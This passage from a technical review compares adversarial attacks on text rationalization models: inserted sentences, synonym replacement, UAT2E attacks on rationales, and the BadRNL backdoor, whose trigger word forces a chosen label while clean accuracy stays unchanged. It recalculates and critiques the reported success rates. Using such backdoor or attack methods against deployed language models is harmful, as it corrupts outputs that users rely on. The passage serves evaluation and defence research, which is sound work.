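Chen and colleagues also measured rationale F1 and the attack capture rate, which is the share of inserted words that the generator selects. For VIB on the hotel reviews, the capture rate was only 18.4% and rationale F1 fell only from 23.5 to 22.6, while accuracy fell by almost 35 points. These figures are consistent with the generator mostly selecting the adjective, since "dirty" is only one of the four words in "My car is dirty".

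On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against a passage, VIB was right 91.1% of the time when it selected the annotated evidence but not the inserted sentence, and 73.6% of the time when it selected the inserted sentence but not the evidence. When its generator was trained on human annotations, VIB selected the inserted sentence in 89% of cases, compared with 56% without that training, and lost more accuracy.

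### Training the generator to skip insertions

In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) inserted false statements into passages and trained the generator to select everything except the inserted words. The statements were similar to the claims being checked. For the claim that FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000, for example, they inserted the statement that "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne" was founded in 1998.

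They compared this model with a standard classifier trained on clean examples and with one that also trained on attacked examples. MultiRC asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct, and SQuAD asks the model to find the answer in the passage. The scores on attacked inputs were:

| Data and encoder | Clean training | Attacked examples added | Generator also trained to skip insertions | Inserted words still selected |
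|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC, BERT | 62.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 1.4% |
| FEVER, BERT | 78.9 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 0.2% |
| SQuAD, BERT | 62.8 | 80.4 | 83.1 | 27.8% |
| MultiRC, RoBERTa | 76.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 6.0% |
| FEVER, RoBERTa | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 0.9% |
| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 81.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 16.1% |

The average gain over clean training is 10.4 points, though this average mixes two measures, answer F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the others. About eight of those points come from training on attacked examples, which needs no generator, and the generator adds the other 2.4.

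The generator also selected between 95.8% and 99.7% of the original words. It filtered out one kind of insertion but still passed nearly the whole passage to the predictor. A rationale that long gives very little information about which words the prediction depends on.

A version trained to select the human-annotated evidence instead, also using attacked examples, selected only 14% to 24% of the original words. Its average accuracy under attack on FEVER and MultiRC was 83.2%, compared with 83.1% for the filter. So the model didn't need long selections to resist this attack, but neither result tests whether other words from the original passage would mislead the predictor.

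### Replaced words and a changing denominator

The largest reported fall in a success rate comes from AT-BMC, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*. Its training includes texts with altered names, places and numbers, and small changes to the word vectors. The PWWS attack replaced words in film reviews with the synonyms most likely to change the prediction. Its success rate was 96.67% against an ordinary BERT classifier and 26.92% against AT-BMC.

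These percentages count only reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack. Li and colleagues ran the test on 100 reviews and also reported accuracy afterwards, so the missing counts follow by arithmetic. AT-BMC was still right on 38 reviews. If those are the 73.08% on which the attack failed, it was right on only 52 to begin with:

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | AT-BMC |
|---|---|---|
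| Correct before the attack | 90 | 52 |
| Correct after the attack | 3 | 38 |
| Successes among reviews correct beforehand | 87/90 = 96.7% | 14/52 = 26.9% |
| Wrong predictions among all reviews afterwards | 97% | 62% |
| Drop in accuracy | 87 points | 14 points |

The published results for two other attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, also imply that AT-BMC classified 52 reviews correctly before the attack. That is hard to reconcile with its 94% accuracy on the full test set. If it had classified 94 of these 100 reviews correctly, and the same 38 had still been classified correctly under attack, the success rate would have been 56/94, or 60%. AT-BMC still looks more robust than the baseline, but the improvement may be about half as large as the published rates suggest.

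PWWS also changed more words when attacking AT-BMC, an average of 17.4% per review compared with 5.9% for the baseline. This could mean that AT-BMC was harder to fool, but 17.4% of a 217-word review is about 38 words, and some of the altered reviews may no longer have fit their original label.

Neither rate measures content dependence in a rationalization model. AT-BMC's classifier reads the full text, and another part of the network marks the rationale after receiving the predicted label, so the classifier can't depend on a code in the rationale. Li and colleagues conclude that robust models give better rationales, but the effect in their comparison is modest. Removing adversarial training lowered rationale F1 from 50.6 to 47.7 on film reviews and from 57.3 to 54.7 on MultiRC.

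### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

All of these attacks try to change the prediction, whereas UAT2E, which Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, tries to change the rationale and keep the prediction. It uses the model's gradients to choose 25 words, which it inserts in five groups into every input. One version pushes the generator away from the words it originally selected, and another pushes it towards the inserted words.

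Success therefore has two parts. Accuracy should change by less than five points, and the rationale should get worse. Zhang, Kong and colleagues measure the second part only on inputs whose prediction stayed the same, because a changed prediction usually comes with a larger change in the rationale. They compared UAT2E with Chen and colleagues' sentences, using SPECTRA on beer appearance:

| Measure | UAT2E | Inserted sentences |
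|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 91.67% → 91.13% | 91.07% → 76.92% |
| Rationale F1 before and after | 38.56 → 26.94 | 38.30 → 37.04 |
| Inserted words selected | 51.13% | 14.91% |
| Earlier selections kept | 58.48% | 83.29% |
| Earlier selections kept within the annotated passage | 83.08% | 90.74% |

(The paper prints drops of 14.75 in accuracy and 3.95 in F1 for the inserted sentences, which don't match its own before-and-after scores. The last two measures have "F1" in their names, but the printed formulas give the share of earlier selections that the generator kept.)

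A success rate based on predictions would capture almost none of UAT2E's effect, because the error rate rose only from 8.3% to 8.9%. But the generator selected half of the inserted words, and rationale F1 fell by nearly a third. The inserted sentences made predictions worse but hardly changed the rationale, so a measure based on rationales would make that attack look weak.

UAT2E's result could come from a predictor that relies on the content of the selected words. The generator kept 83% of its earlier selections from the annotated passage, so the predictor often still had the evidence it needed. But Zhang, Kong and colleagues report that for RNP on beer appearance, 57.0% of the affected samples shifted towards punctuation or other meaningless words. If the predictor is still right when it receives only those words, it may be using a code, or it may just be giving a default answer. Testing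 it on the newly selected words alone, from equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, would help distinguish these cases.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues call this shift "degeneration", but a generator can select meaningless words under attack without having used them as a signal during training.

Training RNP on Li and colleagues' altered texts, which are meant to make predictions more robust, did not noticeably protect the rationales. On film reviews, one version of the model became more vulnerable.

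The inserted sentences lowered SPECTRA's accuracy by 14.2 points in Zhang, Kong and colleagues' experiment, but by only 5.7 points in Chen and colleagues' own. Differences in the test reviews probably explain part of the gap. The larger class makes up 68.9% of the reviews in Chen and colleagues' set. Zhang, Kong and colleagues' set is the same size as the annotated appearance set, which is almost entirely positive. Nearly all the sentences added to such a set would be negative, so the two drops average over very different mixes of attacks.

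### A high rate before the attack begins

In a backdoor attack, someone who controls training teaches a model to give a chosen label whenever a particular word or sentence, the trigger, appears in the input. *Backdooring Rationalization* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, BadRNL. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the chosen label. Without defenses, BadRNL reached an ASR of 100% on both FEVER and MultiRC.

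They also measured models with no backdoor, and some of those rates were high too. Cbat, in the table below, is an earlier backdoor method:

| Data and trigger | Clean model | Cbat | BadRNL | BadRNL's increase over the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, word | 7.57% | 61.23% | 100% | 92.4 points |
| FEVER, sentence | 26.87% | 61.81% | 100% | 73.1 points |
| MultiRC, word | 64.19% | 89.11% | 100% | 35.8 points |
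| MultiRC, sentence | 75.04% | 91.10% | 100% | 25.0 points |

Subtracting the clean model's rate can reverse a comparison between datasets. With a word trigger, Cbat's attack success rate is 28 points higher on MultiRC than on FEVER, but its increase over the clean model is 25 points on MultiRC and 54 on FEVER. BadRNL's increases also differ widely, even where its rate is 100%.

Kong and colleagues suggest that MultiRC may have features that make it more vulnerable even without a backdoor. A more ordinary explanation is that the clean model, which was right only about 60% of the time, often gave the chosen label anyway. Measuring the rate on the same inputs without the trigger would show how much the trigger contributed.

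The baseline also changes with the defense. After adversarial training, the clean model's rate for a word trigger on MultiRC fell from 64.19% to 11.02%, while BadRNL's stayed at 100%. BadRNL's increase over the clean model therefore grew from about 36 points to about 89.

The backdoor result shows that a model can learn to base its prediction on an arbitrary word without obvious signs on clean data. On FEVER with a word trigger, the clean model had an accuracy of 69.33% and a rationale F1 score of 42.33, while the backdoored model had 68.76% and 42.17. The result doesn't show that ordinary joint training creates a code. The tampered training data links the trigger to the label, so the trigger isn't a trivial pattern in Liu and colleagues' sense, and the link doesn't depend on what the generator selects.

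### Which rates can be compared

Even two rates from the same kind of attack may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for cases where the rule for counting successes makes mistakes:

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Here α is the true success probability, TPR is the share of real successes that the rule counts, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If α is 50% for two systems and the rule is 80% accurate on both, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%, because the rule overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

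For the selection attack, successes with real opposing evidence are false positives if we want to measure how often words without such evidence fool the predictor. In the earlier example with human readers, 60 of the 180 successes on 200 reviews were of this kind. So α is 120/200, or 60%, and the rule wrongly counts 60 of the other 80 attacks, or 75%, as successes. The formula gives the measured rate, 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 90%. On a dataset with fewer mixed reviews, the rule might wrongly count only 25%. The measured rate would then be 70%, although the predictor would be just as vulnerable to words without such evidence.

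For the attacks in this section, the comparisons come out as follows:

| Rates | Comparable? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Selection attacks on RNP and on RNP with A2I | Yes | Use the same reviews, rationale length and attacker training, with new attackers against frozen models |
| Selection attacks on two sets of reviews | Partly | Average the class-wise rates and check how many reviews contain real opposing evidence |
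| Full-text and rationalization models in Chen and colleagues' experiment | Yes | The inserted sentences are the same, but the difference largely reflects what the generator selects |
| Inserted sentences in Chen and colleagues' and Zhang, Kong and colleagues' experiments | No | The test reviews appear to have very different class balances |
| Ordinary BERT and AT-BMC under word replacement | After recalculation | Count all 100 reviews and give the accuracy before the attack |
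| BadRNL on FEVER and on MultiRC | Only as increases | The clean models start from very different rates |
| UAT2E's rationale measures and any rate based on predictions | No | They measure different outputs, so a full evaluation needs both |
| Selection attacks and attacks by insertion, replacement or backdoor | No | Only the selection attack keeps the text and the trained predictor fixed while replacing the generator |
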